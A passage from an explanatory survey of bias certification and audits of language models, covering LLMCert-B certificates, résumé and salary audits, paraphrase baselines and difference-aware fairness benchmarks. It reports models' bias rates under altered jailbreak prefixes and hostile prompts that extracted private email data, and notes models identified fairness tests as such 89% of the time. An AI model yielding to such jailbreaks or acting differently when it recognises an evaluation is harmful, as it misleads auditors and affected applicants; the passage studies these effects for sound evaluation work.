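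Chaudhary and colleagues also consider it futile to seek a proof for every prompt, because a determined attacker can always find one that produces a biased reply. Their method, LLMCert-B, instead bounds the probability of an unbiased result on random prompts. The specification has three parts:

- A set of prompts that are identical except for the word that names the group. One set asks the model to complete a sentence about a profession, first for a man and then for a woman.
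- A probability distribution over such sets. In the experiments, the sampler places the same random text in front of every prompt in a set.
- A bias detector, which compares the replies to all the prompts in a set and labels the result biased or unbiased.

Despite the paper's title, this is closer to dependency fairness than to counterfactual fairness, because changing the group leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

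To produce a certificate, LLMCert-B draws 50 sets independently, counts the biased results and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. Suppose none of the 50 results is biased. If the true rate of biased results were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. A two-sided 95% interval rules out every p for which this chance is below 2.5%, so its upper limit satisfies

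(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) = 7.1%.

The certificate therefore gives 95% confidence that at most 7.1% of random prompt sets produce a biased result. If one of the 50 results were biased, the interval would run from 0.05% to 10.6%. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the sample sizes for census classifiers, would give an upper limit of 19% after 50 unbiased results. Lowering the Clopper–Pearson limit to 1% takes about 370 unbiased results in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,700.

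Like VeriFair, the method works on closed models of any size. But the certificate covers only one model, one set of original prompts and one distribution of added text. It does not apply to an employer's real prompts unless the sampler draws from them. It also allows rare failures that an attacker could look for.

The detector is a more serious weakness. For the prompts about professions, its labels matched human judgments in only 76% of cases. The 7.1% limit applies to results that the detector labels biased, and the rate that people would call biased could be much higher or lower. The detector can also label a refusal as unbiased, so a model that refuses every request could receive an excellent certificate.

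Chaudhary and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows results for five of them on 250 pairs of prompts about professions. The last two columns give average lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unbiased result. A jailbreak is text designed to get past a model's safety training.

| Model | Unbiased with no added text | Random tokens added | Altered jailbreaks added |
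| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93% to 100% | 92% to 100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92% to 100% | 80% to 96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 92% to 100% | 60% to 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92% to 100% | 44% to 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 92% to 100% | 22% to 42% |

The random-token column mostly reflects the sample size, because 50 unbiased results out of 50 give a lower bound of 93% and no model could have scored higher. The models do differ in the last column, which also shows an advantage of sampling over a single test. GPT-4 gave unbiased results 99.9% of the time with the original jailbreak but did worse with random variations of it.

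The same research group, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), later made such specifications easier to write with *Lumos*, a programming language for describing distributions of prompts, including the ones above. Their new results concern privacy and driving rather than fairness. For example, they found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under hostile prompts. They describe statistical certification as the strongest guarantee attainable for deployed language models. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) offers another kind of guarantee for models that score or judge. It aims to make any sufficiently large bias indistinguishable from noise, without listing the possible biases, and mentions loan decisions as a possible use.

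### Résumé audits that disagree

Audits of hiring decisions use more realistic prompts, but they reach different conclusions about which group benefits. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 6,006 real job postings. For each posting, they created four pairs of applicants who differed only in having a typically Black or typically White name, and asked the models whether to call each applicant back. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Similarly, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex differences favoured women.

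Gao and colleagues suggest that newer safety training methods reversed the bias. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't test it, and only one of the models they studied is from the older generation.

Their counts also show how far apart two definitions of fairness can be for the same model:

| Model | Pairs with different decisions | Gap in callback rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.8% | 2.12 points, favouring White names |
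| Gemma 4 31B | 2.3% | 0.67 points, favouring Black names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2% | 3.01 points, favouring Black names |

The last column measures demographic parity, and the middle column counts violations of dependency fairness, to the extent that a name can represent race. For Llama 3.1 8B, only the Black applicant got a callback in about 2,180 pairs, and only the White applicant did in about 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out in the callback rates, but they still affect the individual applicants.

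Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, again changing only the name. Each model rated the applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In shortlisting, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, and its margin of error included zero. The study used only 12 basic profiles for each field, and in lending and triage it could have missed small effects on rankings.

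The form of the test mattered at least as much as race. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by an average of 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically clear. When four identical applications appeared together under names from different racial groups, the models always ranked them equal. The models described such a request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when asked its purpose in a separate session. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so these ties don't show that a model was hiding a preference. Comparing identical résumés side by side therefore gives almost no information. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that passing a test in one format doesn't certify a model for any other.

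Keita and colleagues found a sex bias in the opposite direction from most of Gao's results. They wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

But the male and female versions also contained different descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. With identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates significantly in three of four models acting as recruiters, but only one of four acting as experts. Part of the original gap therefore came from wording that an employer might consider relevant. Both audits may be right, since a model could call women back more often and also suggest lower pay for them,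 and an audit of callbacks alone would not detect the lower pay.

Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

### Robustness without a norm

A changed decision is weak evidence of bias if harmless edits change decisions just as often. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's sex in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. They then repeated an earlier study of medical decisions with paraphrases as the baseline, and only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect of the patient's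 sex or the writing style. The same method can detect bias, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that demographic changes altered about 11% of the judgments that Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 each made about workers. The baseline rate, without demographic changes, was zero for Claude and 9% for DeepSeek, so most of DeepSeek's changes could be general instability rather than a response to demographics.

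A model that denies an applicant an interview because of their name violates dependency fairness, even if swapping a synonym would also have changed the decision. The baseline rate at which synonym swaps change decisions matters for a different claim, that the model is especially sensitive to sex or race.

It also reveals a failure of robustness, since a paraphrase should not change a diagnosis. That requirement is hard to state precisely because text has no natural norm. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. When LLMCert-B adds noise to the numerical encoding of a jailbreak, the result may correspond to no real text, a problem it shares with the verification competition's sentence benchmark. Earlier work also commonly used lists of interchangeable words, which Chaudhary and colleagues dismiss as toy specifications.

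A useful robustness claim for a résumé scorer would have to specify which résumés mean the same thing. This requires someone to choose a similarity metric, as individual fairness does. Sampling paraphrases also gives the same kind of certificate as sampling name changes, so robustness loses most of the advantage over fairness that it has for images. Robustness is still easier in one respect, because people generally agree that a true paraphrase should not change a decision, but they don't always agree that changing a person's group should make no difference.

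### When identical treatment is the wrong standard

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fair model must sometimes treat groups differently. For example, an American clothing store that bans headwear can forbid a job applicant to wear a baseball cap to an interview, but it may have to allow a hijab. A synagogue hiring an executive director can restrict its search to Reform Jews. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded identical treatment, so a model that ignored all group differences could get a perfect score on those 32.

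They built eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions the correct answer singles out a group, and in the other half it treats the groups alike. They use two scores:

difference awareness = A / (all questions where a group difference matters)

contextual awareness = A / (A + questions where the model wrongly singles out a group although none should be),

where A is the number of questions in which the model correctly singles out a group. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on the first measure. A model that singles out the right group whenever one exists, but also singles one out in every other question, scores 1 on the first measure and 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 on the second.

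Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on older fairness benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. Given such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might answer that neither sex was.

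Half of the benchmarks are based on facts or law, and the other half on values. One value-based benchmark covers which groups deserve extra efforts to increase their representation in an occupation, and many people would reject the answer scored as correct. Wang and colleagues accept this disagreement and let users choose the benchmarks that match their values.

The objection is weak for an ordinary résumé score, because American law forbids employers to use race or sex in hiring, with narrow exceptions. It matters more if the employer also asks the model about dress codes or religious accommodation. A certificate that counted every difference between groups as bias would then penalise correct answers. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid this by excluding prompts where the attribute is relevant, such as a question about preparing to become a parent. Someone has to identify those prompts before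 sampling begins.
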